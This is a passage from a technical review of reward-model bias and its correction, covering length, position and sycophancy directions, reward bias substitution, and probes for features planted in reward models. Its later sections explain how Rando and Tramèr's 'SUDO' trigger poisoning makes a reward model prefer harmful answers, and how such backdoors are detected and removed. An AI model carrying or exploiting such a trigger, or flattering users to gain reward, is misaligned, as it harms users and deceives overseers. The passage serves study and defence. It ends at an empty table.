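| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

A model that prefers "high" on nearly every answer can't show much calibration. Removing the average preference lets smaller differences between answers determine its choice, which would explain why the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B doubled at full strength. AllenAI and Skywork-Llama were already better calibrated, and full removal reduced their correlations by more than half. Their directions evidently contained useful information as well as bias. The best strength differs between models, and finding it requires labelled answers. Choosing it from this table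 would also overstate the benefit, because the same answers would be used to choose the strength and measure its effect.

### Position

To test for position bias, Fein and colleagues moved the correct option among positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other models favoured the first. On the maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 percentage points, and projecting out the position directions reduced it to 4.3.

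The projection had much less effect in the newer models. AllenAI's figure fell from 10.8 to 7.9, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's fell from 17.2 to 16.0, and Skywork-Llama's stayed at about 7.6. These directions are also confounded, because an answer at position B contains the letter B. A second version of the test avoids this by listing the options in a sentence without letters, so the answer's text is identical in both conditions and only the order of the options in the prompt differs. The results were similar. Skywork-Llama's accuracy differed by 24.3 points between prompts with the correct option first and prompts with it last, and the projection reduced this gap only to 19.1.

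### Agreement with the user

In the last set of contrasts, the user adds "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options, and the model scores one answer that agrees with the user and one that doesn't. On questions that a model got right without the suggestion, a wrong suggestion meant that it scored the wrong answer higher in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases.

Agreeing with the user is also useful, since the user may be right when the model is wrong. Fein and colleagues therefore measured how often a correct suggestion led to the correct answer on questions the model got wrong unaided. On the maths questions, this figure was 96.3% for AllenAI. Projecting out the agreement direction cut it to 27.6% and raised the rate at which the model followed wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

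In other cases, the projection reduced the use of both wrong and correct suggestions. On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time after the projection, down from 36.5%, but its use of correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Across all five models, the useful rate on the maths questions ended between 24.6% and 29.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The projection seems to have removed most of the information the models could use from the user's suggestion, whether it was right or wrong.

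This contrast is also confounded, because an answer that agrees with the user repeats words the user has just written, while the alternative answer doesn't. Shinoda and colleagues treat such overlap between prompt and answer as a bias in its own right. A direction computed from these pairs may therefore encode repetition, agreement or both. To separate them, a researcher could have the user say "I don't think the answer is Paris" and then compare the answer "Paris", which repeats the user's word but disagrees with the user, with another answer.

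### Which biases fit a single direction?

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position biases "low-complexity" because a linear correction works reasonably well on them, and agreement and model-style biases "high-complexity" because it doesn't. They measure how similar an answer is to a model's style by comparing the probability that model assigns to the answer with the probabilities nine other models assign to it. Rewards rose with similarity to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in all five reward models, with rank correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The analysis doesn't control for quality, so part of this correlation may arise because Qwen2.5 assigns high probability to well-written answers.

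To support the division, they trained a logistic regression classifier on each contrast, projected out the direction it had learned, and trained a second classifier on what was left. If a bias occupies a single direction, the second classifier should do no better than chance.

| Contrast | AUC before removal (range over five models) | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.837 to 1.000 | 0.509 to 0.770 |
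| Hedging | 0.812 to 1.000 | 0.516 to 0.561 |
| Position | 0.642 to 0.935 | 0.511 to 0.539 |
| Model style | 0.659 to 0.850 | 0.534 to 0.621 |
| Agreement with right or wrong claims | 0.491 to 0.771 | 0.378 to 0.534 |

In AllenAI, removing one direction lowers the AUC for length from 0.996 to 0.509, which is close to chance and fits the idea that a single direction encodes length. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the AUC falls only from 1.000 to 0.770, so considerable information about length remains. Fein and colleagues suggest that this smaller model encodes length along several directions. However, the test removes a direction found by logistic regression, while their corrections remove the difference of means. *LEACE* proved that equalising the two means leaves no linear signal in the data used for the fit, so 0.770 may overstate how much information about length their correction leaves.

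The table doesn't separate the two classes very well. After one removal, style is about as hard to detect as length. Position is almost undetectable in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where the AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.511, but projecting it out barely reduced that model's position bias, so a probe's failure after removal doesn't guarantee that the bias is gone. The bias may have persisted because position affects different questions in different ways, which an average over questions can't capture.

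Unlike the other rows, the agreement row compares agreement with a wrong claim to agreement with a right one, so a classifier can succeed only if the activations contain information about which claims are correct. A low AUC is therefore compatible with a single clean direction for agreement, and Fein and colleagues interpret it as a sign that both kinds of agreement share a direction. If so, agreement resists correction because the model also needs the information along that direction, not because the bias has complicated geometry. The calibration results also suggest this.

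### Do the corrections carry over to other answers?

RewardBench2 covers chat, safety and reasoning, so it is a harder test of a length direction that came from maths solutions. The rank correlation between length and reward on these answers fell from 0.611 to 0.067 in DeBERTa. It rose in the four newer models, from 0.369 to 0.441 in AllenAI, from 0.465 to 0.496 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, from 0.267 to 0.305 in Skywork-Llama, and from 0.296 to 0.305 in Skywork-Qwen-8B. Fein and colleagues count only AllenAI's rise as statistically significant.

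They expected this rise because the newer models had penalised wordy maths solutions and the projection removes the penalty. The rise shows that the direction still tracks length on other kinds of text, but not that the models became less biased. All four already gave longer answers higher rewards on RewardBench2, and the correction strengthened that tendency. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the longer answers deserved their higher rewards, which we can't tell from a correlation.

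The same models can penalise length on one set of answers and reward it on another. Projecting out a direction removes the same weight from the reward head for both sets of answers, so it can't correct both of these opposite biases.

Fein and colleagues also checked that the corrected models could still tell good answers from bad. No correction lowered any model's accuracy on RewardBench2 by more than 2.3 percentage points. They tested statistically whether the average drop across the five models was less than five points, and all the corrections passed. They chose five points because it is about the spread among the top five models in the public ranking.

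That five-point margin is generous. A loss that large would move the leading model to about fifth place and increase Skywork-Llama's errors by nearly half, from 10.6% of the questions to 15.6%. Averaging also hides differences between models. DeBERTa makes up a fifth of the average but has almost no accuracy to lose, since it scores 26.4% on a benchmark where guessing among four answers gives 25%. The length correction lowered AllenAI's score by 1.9 points, which increased its errors by about 9%. The measured losses are small enough to support the conclusion that ranking is mostly preserved, but passing the test adds little further evidence.

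Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the rewards. In one of the Skywork models, projecting out the hedging direction cut the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers from 20.22 to 5.23, although accuracy changed by less than a point in all three. The reward head is linear, so about three-quarters of the gap must have come from the direction that was supposed to represent hedging. A plausible explanation is that a reward model's final activations vary mostly with overall reward. Any two groups of answers with different rewards would then differ along roughly the same direction, whatever else distinguishes them.

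The size of these gaps doesn't affect best-of-N selection, but in reinforcement learning, cutting the spread of rewards to a quarter acts like quadrupling the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

The last test is closer to how developers use reward models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, with and without the length correction. Fein and colleagues computed new directions from the longest and shortest answers to separate sets of prompts. This avoids the rewriting confound, though a model's longest answers may still differ from its shortest in other ways. The results therefore apply to new prompts similar to those used to compute the directions, and they don't test the direction from the rewritten solutions.

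On AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended instructions, a judge model compared the corrected and uncorrected picks, adjusting for length, so 50% means no change in quality.

| Model | Length correlation within prompts, AlpacaEval | Win rate of corrected picks (%) | Accuracy of picks, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4 | 32.8 → 36.4 |
| AllenAI | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2 | 71.5 → 71.3 |
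| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5 | 68.3 → 68.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8 | 65.8 → 65.7 |

On AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the length correlation in every model. The picks improved for four models and got worse for the AllenAI model, where the direction may have carried something useful besides length. On the maths questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models hardly changed, probably because their rewards already had almost no correlation with length among these answers.

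Fein and colleagues compared their method with one by Huang and colleagues, which fits a single curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, Huang's method cut the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116, because a curve fitted across prompts can't capture how length affects reward on each prompt. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one, since selection compares only answers to the same prompt. On the maths questions, Huang's method lowered the accuracy of AllenAI's picks from 71.5% to 67.9%.

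### Overwriting neurons instead of removing a direction

Shinoda and colleagues developed an alternative that works on individual neurons throughout the model. They ran 500 preference pairs through a reward model and correlated each neuron's activation at the last token with five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fixed the most strongly correlated neurons at their median activations, so that the features could no longer affect the reward through those neurons, though they could still act through the others.

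The method overwrote 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a small reward model, and 0.085% of those in FsfairX. In the example about autumn leaves, it reversed FsfairX's preference for the long, false answer. Its effects on the benchmarks were much smaller. When the better answer was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.93% to 78.02%. Subtracting 0.001 points per character raised it to 85.12%, and the curve-fitting method of Huang and colleagues raised it to 85.95%.

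Those simpler corrections can also make a reward model less accurate. On RM-Bench, which pairs answers that differ in style, curve fitting raised FsfairX's accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% when the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% when the better answer did. Overwriting neurons changed neither figure by more than one point. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the trade-off, but it also did little to correct FsfairX. When FsfairX labelled new preference data, it chose the longer answer in 63.2% of pairs before the intervention and 63.4% after.

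Language models trained on the relabelled data nevertheless improved. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX's labels and from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM's. The intervention barely changed FsfairX's measured biases, so the cause of the first gain is unclear.

Most of the selected neurons are in early layers, and Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the models pick up these biases through shallow processing. But they selected neurons for their correlation with the feature, and an ordinary language model also encodes surface features early. The result shows where length can be read from the model's activations, and the intervention's weak effect suggests that many of these neurons have little influence on the reward.

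### Do ArmoRM's labelled heads measure what they name?

ArmoRM seems to offer an alternative to probing, because its developers trained a separate, named linear head for each of its 19 objectives. Each head is in effect a labelled direction, though no single direction gives the model's final reward.

An independent audit tested whether ArmoRM's heads measure the attributes they are named after. It trained probes on the model's final activations to predict whether each head's score would be above or below its median, and accuracy ranged from 74% to 92%. High accuracy was almost guaranteed, because each score is a linear function of the final activation. Accuracy fell short of 100% at least partly because the audit first compressed the activations to 50 dimensions.

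A more useful test compared the scores with human judgements. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, people rated answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities that match five of the heads. The audit selected pairs of these answers that differed by at least two points on one quality and by at most one point on the others. It also tested the heads on 800 ordinary preference pairs from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, in which annotators chose the more helpful or the less harmful answer.

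| Head | Agreement with preferences, hh-rlhf (%) | Agreement with ratings, targeted pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9 | 67.0 |
| Correctness | 44.5 | 64.5 |
| Coherence | 46.9 | 67.1 |
| Complexity | 38.0 | 85.7 |
| Verbosity | 39.0 | 95.0 |

The verbosity head clearly measures something close to verbosity. It scores low on ordinary preferences only because annotators often chose the less verbose answer. The evidence that the helpfulness head measures helpfulness is weaker, because on the pairs that differed in helpfulness, four heads with other names agreed with the ratings slightly more often, at 71% to 72%. With 200 pairs, this difference could be chance.

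Some success on these five heads was to be expected, because they were trained on an earlier HelpSteer dataset with the same rating scales. Several of the audit's other labels, such as "engagement" and "depth", don't appear in ArmoRM's published list of objectives, so the audit may have attached its results for the remaining heads to the wrong names.

Even the reliable labels don't give separate measurements. Over 1,600 answers, the rank correlation was 0.94 between the helpfulness and correctness scores and 0.77 between the complexity and verbosity scores. The heads' weight vectors are nearly at right angles, and the overlap between them explained only 28% of the variation in these correlations. The rest presumably comes from the activations, in which the qualities vary together. A developer therefore may not be able to change one quality without changing another, even if their weight vectors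 are at right angles.

### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

Correlated features also cause a problem when a developer removes one spurious feature from the reward, because training then pushes the policy towards another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

They give a simple case that can be solved exactly. Suppose each answer has three features, which are length, expressed confidence and true quality, and the reward is their sum. In the reference model's answers, the features follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. Training to the optimum then shifts the average features by Σc/β, where c lists the reward's weights. Before the correction c is (1, 1, 1), and removing length from the reward changes it to (0, 1, 1). The correction therefore changes the trained policy's averages by

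confidence: −Σ₁₂/β  quality: −Σ₁₃/β

where Σ₁₂ is the covariance of length with confidence and Σ₁₃ that of length with quality. Suppose β is 1 and every feature has a variance of 1. If hedging makes answers longer, so that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, removing the reward for length raises average confidence by 0.5. The reward for confidence hasn't changed. What has gone is the reward for length, which had been holding confidence down. If longer answers also tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.3, quality falls by 0.3.

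Both results depend on the covariances in the reference model's answers, which a fixed test set doesn't contain. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They construct four reference models for which the same correction looks identical on the test set. After training, it succeeds in one, succeeds while shifting a second bias in another, and lowers true quality in the remaining two.

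They also looked for substitution in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, using Skywork-Llama as the reward model and subtracting a penalty for each token. They did four training runs at each penalty strength. Answers averaged 204 tokens with no penalty and 170 with the strongest. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed at about 61%. On TriviaQA, where the model must write its own answer, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with its AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty left all of these measures close to their starting values, so the penalty was responsible for the changes.

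The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm that neither answer length nor a multiple-choice test reveals, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. A four-point rise in confidence can't explain a 15-point fall in accuracy, and Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the trained policy earned more of its reward through confident wording. The fall in accuracy is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the final accuracy is 29% to 52%.

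Some evidence suggests that biases are linked inside reward models too. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding by Beigi and colleagues that answers exploiting a reward model through length and answers exploiting it through flattery fell in nearly the same region of its activations. A detector trained on one also detected the other, and a policy trained to exploit one also exploited the other more. Projecting out a length direction in such a model could easily alter how it scores flattery.

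In their best-of-64 experiment, Lamparth and colleagues did not measure confidence or flattery in the selected answers. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. To provide that evidence, they recommend selecting answers or training with the corrected reward model, using at least two different reference models, and then measuring the length, confidence, flattery and quality of the resulting answers.

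## Do probes recover features planted in reward models?

Planting a feature in a reward model lets researchers test a probe against a preference they chose themselves. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) appears to be the only published study to do this, and it covers one model and one feature. Its linear probe did little better than guessing, but the activations had been processed in a way that could hide the feature from a linear probe.

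### Two ways to plant a feature

One way to plant a feature in a reward model is to make it correlate with the preferred answer in the training data. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in Anthropic's hh-rlhf preference pairs. If they placed the phrase independently on each answer, only the chosen answer has it in 64% of pairs, and only the rejected answer has it in 4%. When just one answer has the phrase, the odds that annotators chose that answer are therefore 16 times what they would be without the phrase. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward model that fits these data perfectly adds ln 16, or about 2.8 points, to the reward of any answer with the phrase.

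Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, planted several features at once and reversed their correlations in the test data. In one task, a language model recommends one of two hotels, whose true value depends mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven other fields, such as building age, correlate with better hotels in training and with worse ones in testing. In another task, the safer of two answers usually has more emojis in training and fewer in testing. A model that relies on the planted features will do badly on the reversed data.

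The other way to plant a feature is to poison a share of the preference pairs. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) did this to the part of hh-rlhf in which annotators chose the less harmful answer. They added "SUDO" to the end of each poisoned prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. A reward model trained on this data should prefer harmful answers when the prompt contains "SUDO" and harmless ones otherwise.

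The model can reward the stock phrase by adding a bonus when it appears. A bonus for the trigger would have no effect, because both answers share the prompt and the bonus would cancel. The trigger instead has to change how the reward depends on the answer. Let q be +1 for a harmless answer and −1 for a harmful one, and let t be +1 for an ordinary prompt and −1 for one with the trigger. The reward then has to contain the product q·t, which is in effect the XOR of the two features. A probe may decode t perfectly without detecting this product, but the trigger can change which answer scores higher only through the product.

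Researchers can also add a bias to the score itself. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined a language-model judge's ordinary score with a separate evaluation that favours certain words, formats, tones or self-praise. This guarantees that the final score is biased, but a probe can't find the bias because no reward model has learned it.

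### Did the model learn the feature?

Before fitting a probe, researchers need to confirm that the model learned the planted preference. The simplest check is to compare the model's scores for similar answers with and without the feature. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a reward model this way for a preference for the word "AI". For each of 1,000 prompts that the reward model had not seen in training, GPT-4.1-mini wrote one answer with the word and one without it. The reward model preferred the answer with the word in 76.9% of pairs and gave those answers an average score of 5.84, against 5.23 for the others. Four outside reward models more often preferred the answer without the word, so the answers containing it weren't simply better.

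But outside models differ from the tested one in many ways, so a stricter comparison uses a twin, trained in the same way on the same data but without the planted feature. Rando and Tramèr trained such a twin with 7 billion parameters. It ranked 73% of ordinary test pairs correctly, and the trigger did not affect its behaviour. The poisoned models were about as accurate on ordinary prompts, even when 10% of their training data was poisoned. On prompts with the trigger, their accuracy fell to about 40% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, and to about 30% when more than 5% was.

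A model that ranks 74% of pairs correctly would score 26% if the trigger flipped every ranking, so an accuracy of 30% is close to a complete reversal. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* found that the trigger flipped 92.5% of the correct rankings in the model with 10% poisoning. If it flipped the incorrect rankings equally often, accuracy would be 30%, which matches the observed accuracy.

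The stock phrase also had a measurable effect. Yang and colleagues added it at random to 30% of the test answers, and their standard reward model scored 59.2%, 11.4 points below its twin. But the twin's figures match its results on the unaltered test set, so the two models differed in test set as well as training.

A preference for the phrase also can't account for the whole drop. In 42% of the test pairs, only one answer has the phrase, and a model that always picks that answer will still be right on half of those pairs. To score 59.2% overall, the model must have been right on at most 66% of the remaining pairs, compared with 70.6% for the twin. It apparently learned less about quality as well, perhaps because the phrase already explained so many of the training labels, and projecting out a direction for the phrase could not correct that.

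Both studies also introduced the feature before preference training began. Yang and colleagues started from a language model they had fine-tuned on answers, 80% of which began with the phrase, and Rando and Tramèr included the poisoned examples in their earlier fine-tuning. A probe might therefore find a direction the model learned during that fine-tuning. The twin would have to start from the same fine-tuned model to show what preference training added.

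### What would count as recovery?

A probe can succeed in several ways, and each requires its own test.

| Result | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The probe recognises the feature in held-out examples from the same source | The twin may encode the feature equally well |
| Transfer | The same probe works on other subjects, wordings or datasets | The reward may not depend on the direction |
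| Effect on the reward | Removing the direction removes the planted preference and leaves other preferences in place | The researchers needed labelled examples to find it |
| Discovery | The method finds the feature without being told what to look for | Other planted features may have gone unnoticed |

The table doesn't include a comparison with the true direction because planting a feature doesn't determine one. If we rotate all of a reward model's final activations and rotate w_r in the same way, every feature's direction changes, but w_r·h and therefore the rewards stay the same. Preference data fits both versions equally well. Starting from an existing language model narrows the possibilities but still leaves more than one. For example, the model might reward the stock phrase through a direction it already had for eager openings. A probe that also responded to "Certainly!" would then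 describe the model correctly, even though the researchers planted a different phrase.

Researchers know the true direction only when they construct the activations themselves. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this by choosing 100 random directions in a 50-dimensional space and adding up five of them at a time. For preference data, even the theoretical guarantees are weaker. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden variables, some of them spurious, generate each prompt and answer. They prove that if the spurious attribute can be measured, the other variables are recoverable up to an invertible transformation, which preserves their information but not their directions. Recovering the spurious variables themselves would require stronger assumptions.

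### The poisoned reward model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* used the 7-billion-parameter model that Rando and Tramèr had trained with 10% poisoned examples. It inserted the trigger, SUDO, just before the answer in the harmless hh-rlhf test pairs that the model had ranked correctly. This flipped the ranking in 1,580 pairs, which the detector then had to distinguish from ordinary ones.

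The researchers recorded activations at layer 12, averaged them over each answer's tokens, and subtracted one answer's average from the other's. They then took the absolute value of every coordinate. This gave one vector per pair of answers, which a detector used to predict whether the prompt contained the trigger. The main detector was a small two-layer neural network, which they trained once on raw activations and once on the features of a sparse autoencoder. They also tested a linear probe on the raw activations.

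For comparison, the table includes a second task without planting. The researchers appended a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one, and kept the pairs in which this flipped the ranking.

| Detector | Trigger, accuracy (%) | Trigger, AUC | Appended phrases, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, raw activations | 53.3 | 0.593 | 0.888 |
| Two-layer network, raw activations | 54.3 | 0.611 | 0.852 |
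| Two-layer network, principal components | 34.5 | 0.327 | 0.801 |
| Two-layer network, sparse-autoencoder features | 92.7 | 0.982 | 0.999 |

The paper concludes that raw activations mix the relevant features together and that the sparse autoencoder separates them. But on TruthfulQA, the paper's second dataset, made up of questions that invite common misconceptions, the two-layer network detected the trigger from the same model's raw activations with an AUC of 0.961. The trigger is easy to detect in raw activations at least some of the time. The paper gives no linear-probe result for TruthfulQA, so it isn't clear whether a linear classifier would have been enough.

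### Is the trigger linearly readable?

A probe on the differences between answers can fail even when a probe on single answers would succeed. Suppose the trigger raises an answer's average activation along some direction by 5, and unrelated variation has a standard deviation of 1. A linear probe on single answers would reach an AUC above 0.999. But both answers follow the same prompt, so the trigger raises both by 5, and subtracting one from the other cancels the increase. No probe of any kind on the differences could use this direction to do better than chance.

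A sparse autoencoder could still detect the trigger in this example. Suppose one of its features measures how far the activation exceeds 3 and is zero below that. Without the trigger, the feature is almost always zero for both answers, so the difference is zero. With the trigger, it might be 2.3 for one answer and 1.6 for the other, and the nonzero difference of 0.7 reveals the trigger, with an AUC above 0.99. A feature with a good linear direction can therefore produce the same pattern as in the study, with raw differences near chance and sparse features near perfect.

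Taking absolute values also discards the sign of each difference, which is what the trigger changes. Suppose the better answer leads by 2 along a direction for harmlessness on ordinary prompts and trails by 2 when the trigger is present. The absolute difference is 2 in both cases. The paper dropped the sign because a detector in use wouldn't have labels showing which answer was better.

The appended phrases support this explanation. They differ between the two answers, so subtraction doesn't cancel them, and the linear probe detected them with an AUC of 0.888. The TruthfulQA result may also fit. Many TruthfulQA answers are short, and the two answers to a question can differ greatly in length. If the trigger mainly affects the first few tokens, it will raise the average much more for a four-token answer than for a twelve-token one, leaving a clear difference after subtraction. The difference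 would be almost zero for answers of 60 and 70 tokens.

The AUC of 0.327 for principal components is well below chance, which suggests another problem. Each pair appears in the data twice, once with the trigger and once without, and the paper describes a random split into training and test examples. If one version was in the training set and the other in the test set, a detector that matched the test version to its training counterpart would mislabel it. The same effect could have lowered the linear probe's score.

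A better test would apply the probe to one conversation at a time and keep the sign, as Fein and colleagues do with their difference of means at the last token. The positive examples would contain SUDO, and the negative examples would contain an equally odd word in the same place. Both versions of each conversation would stay on the same side of the train-test split. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes difference-of-means probes on single inputs for language models with planted triggers, but not for reward models.

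A probe for the trigger word would probably succeed, because language models usually retain information about a word that came just before the answer. But it would probably also succeed on an unpoisoned twin, meaning the same model trained without the poisoned data. A high AUC would therefore show that the trigger is linearly readable, without showing that the probe had found the planted preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* didn't run its detectors on a twin, so its sparse-autoencoder classifier may have detected an unusual word rather than anything that poisoning had added.

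### Removing the trigger's effect

The researchers also tried to restore the flipped rankings by changing the activations at layer 12. In one method, which they call raw feature steering, they subtracted a multiple of the average difference between activations with and without the trigger. In another, they took the 200 sparse-autoencoder features (out of 16,384) that the trigger increased most and set them almost to zero.

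| Intervention | Flipped rankings restored (%) | Ordinary rankings still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the average difference | 0.8 | 98.1 |
| Suppressing 200 random sparse features | 14.1 | 95.8 |
| Suppressing the 200 selected sparse features | 95.1 | 95.6 |

The strongest evidence in the study is that suppressing the selected features restored 95.1% of the rankings. Unlike detection, this result shows that the planted preference depends on something these features capture. Running activations through a sparse autoencoder alters them even before any feature is suppressed, but doing so and suppressing random features restored only 14.1% of the rankings. Most of the effect therefore depends on which features the researchers chose. The model's accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only from 41.8% to 41.3%.

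The comparison with raw activations is less informative. The raw-activation method subtracts a single vector from every answer, while the sparse-autoencoder method suppresses up to 200 features, and only where they are active. Projecting out a raw subspace of similar size would be a fairer comparison. The subtraction also left 98.1% of the ordinary rankings intact, so it may have been too weak to change much. However, the paper tried other strengths, and the sparse-autoencoder methods still did better overall.

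A single average difference is also likely to miss this kind of feature, because the trigger's effects on harmless and harmful answers can cancel. Suppose harmless answers score +1 and harmful ones −1 on ordinary prompts, and the trigger swaps these scores. Over equal numbers of both, the average reward is zero with and without the trigger, so the last-layer difference of means has a cosine of zero with w_r. Adding that direction at the last layer or projecting it out would not change the reward. The alignment and dose-response tests would therefore show no effect, even though the trigger reverses every preference. Computing the difference separately for harmless and harmful answers would reveal gaps of −2 and +2.

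Subtracting the average difference at layer 12 could still work, because later layers may combine a signal for the trigger with one for harmfulness. This makes the 0.8% harder to interpret, since the direction, the strength or the layer could have caused the failure.

A third method left the activations unchanged and corrected each answer's reward with a learned linear function of the answer's normalised sparse features. It restored only 21.3% of the flipped hh-rlhf rankings. This makes sense if the trigger activates roughly the same features for both answers, because the correction then adds the same amount to both and can't change their order.

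On TruthfulQA, the same method restored 91.5%, but it may not have needed to counteract the trigger. The better answers in that test are the dataset's reference answers, and the worse ones come from two Llama models. A correction that favoured the style of the reference answers would restore the rankings whether or not it responded to SUDO.

All these methods relied on examples with the known trigger. The study tested whether its detectors transfer to new wordings, but only for appended phrases and paraphrases in a public Skywork model. It didn't train a trigger detector on hh-rlhf and test it on TruthfulQA. It also didn't test whether the methods could discover an unknown trigger, because choosing the 200 features required examples with SUDO. Someone who had never heard of SUDO would have to find it some other way, for instance by searching for inputs that change the rewards.

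### Probes without planting, and planting without probes

Other studies have only half of the necessary design. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applied difference-of-means directions to the reward heads of eight public models with no planted features, looking for faults such as unsupported claims of authority and missing caveats. For each fault, it took pairs in which the model preferred the faulty answer, averaged the differences between the final activations, and removed the resulting directions from w_r. On new pairs with the same faults, the models chose the sound answer 21.1 percentage points more often on average. FsfairX's accuracy rose from 57.5% to 87.0%.

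These directions clearly affect the reward on new examples, but what they represent is less certain. GPT-5-mini wrote the faulty answers for these categories by rewriting the sound ones, so the directions may partly encode that model's style. Liu and colleagues also removed between 1.1 and 2.5 times the full component, which reverses the average reward gap on the pairs used to compute the directions. Comparing a model trained to reward one known fault with an otherwise identical model trained without it would help separate the fault from the style of the rewrites.

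Yang et al. and Moya et al. planted features and measured behaviour but didn't fit probes to the features. The stock phrase would be a good one to probe first, because it appears in the answer, so comparing two answers doesn't cancel it, and the training data imply a bonus of about 2.8 points. Projecting out a last-layer difference of means always closes the average gap on the data used to compute it, so the informative tests would be whether the direction also responds to other eager openings and whether the corrected model ranks new answers more like its twin does.

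## What do features planted in other language models show?

Researchers have apparently probed only one reward model for a planted feature, but they have planted features in many ordinary language models. Experiments on these models can show which of two correlated features a probe learns, how this varies with the layer and the method, and how much the labels matter. Much of this probably carries over to reward models, because a reward model starts out as a language model and keeps nearly all of its layers. The experiments can't show whether a reward depends on a direction, because ordinary language models have no reward head.

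### Models trained to make Bob's mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contains Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he judges 23 + 45 = 78 to be true. In another task, Bob decides whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words such as "not" and "never". They trained 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of twelve tasks and eight base models.

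The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts to tell true statements from false ones, then tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model learned to give, so a probe that fits the labels could have learned either the truth or the model's output. On Bob's prompts, the two differ wherever Bob is mistaken, so a probe that learned the truth will contradict the model there instead of repeating Bob's mistakes.

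Researchers could run the same test on a reward model with a planted preference for a stock phrase. They would train a probe for correctness on answers without the phrase, where the reward mostly follows quality, and then test the probe on answers with the phrase.

Mallen and colleagues measure how much of a performance gap each probe recovers, from 0% if it does no better than a probe trained on Bob's labels to 100% if it matches one trained on the correct labels for Alice. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When they trained it only on Alice's easiest quarter of questions and tested it on Bob's hardest quarter, it still recovered 75%, with an AUC of 0.79. The models had therefore kept a linear signal for the truth in prompts where they had learned to output something else.

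They also built a detector that needs no examples of Bob's errors. It records the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flags any question whose outputs look unusual by comparison. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of up to 0.95. The detector may partly be responding to Bob's name rather than his errors, since it reached AUCs of 0.69 to 0.90 on questions about capital cities, where the models barely learned those errors.

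### Why the ranking of methods changed

In the first version of this work, which covered only arithmetic, Mallen and Belrose concluded that the difference of means generalised best. In the expanded version, logistic regression on contrast pairs ranked first. A contrast pair is two copies of a question, one with the answer "True" appended and the other with "False", and the probe receives the activations from both.

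The results for individual tasks suggest a reason for the change. The table shows the percentage of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions after training on Alice's easy ones. The first two columns are simple averages over five arithmetic tasks and four others (hemispheres, science questions, product reviews and sentence pairs). They leave out capitals and book authors, where the models hardly learned the errors and the percentages are mostly noise.

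| Method | Arithmetic | Other tasks | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
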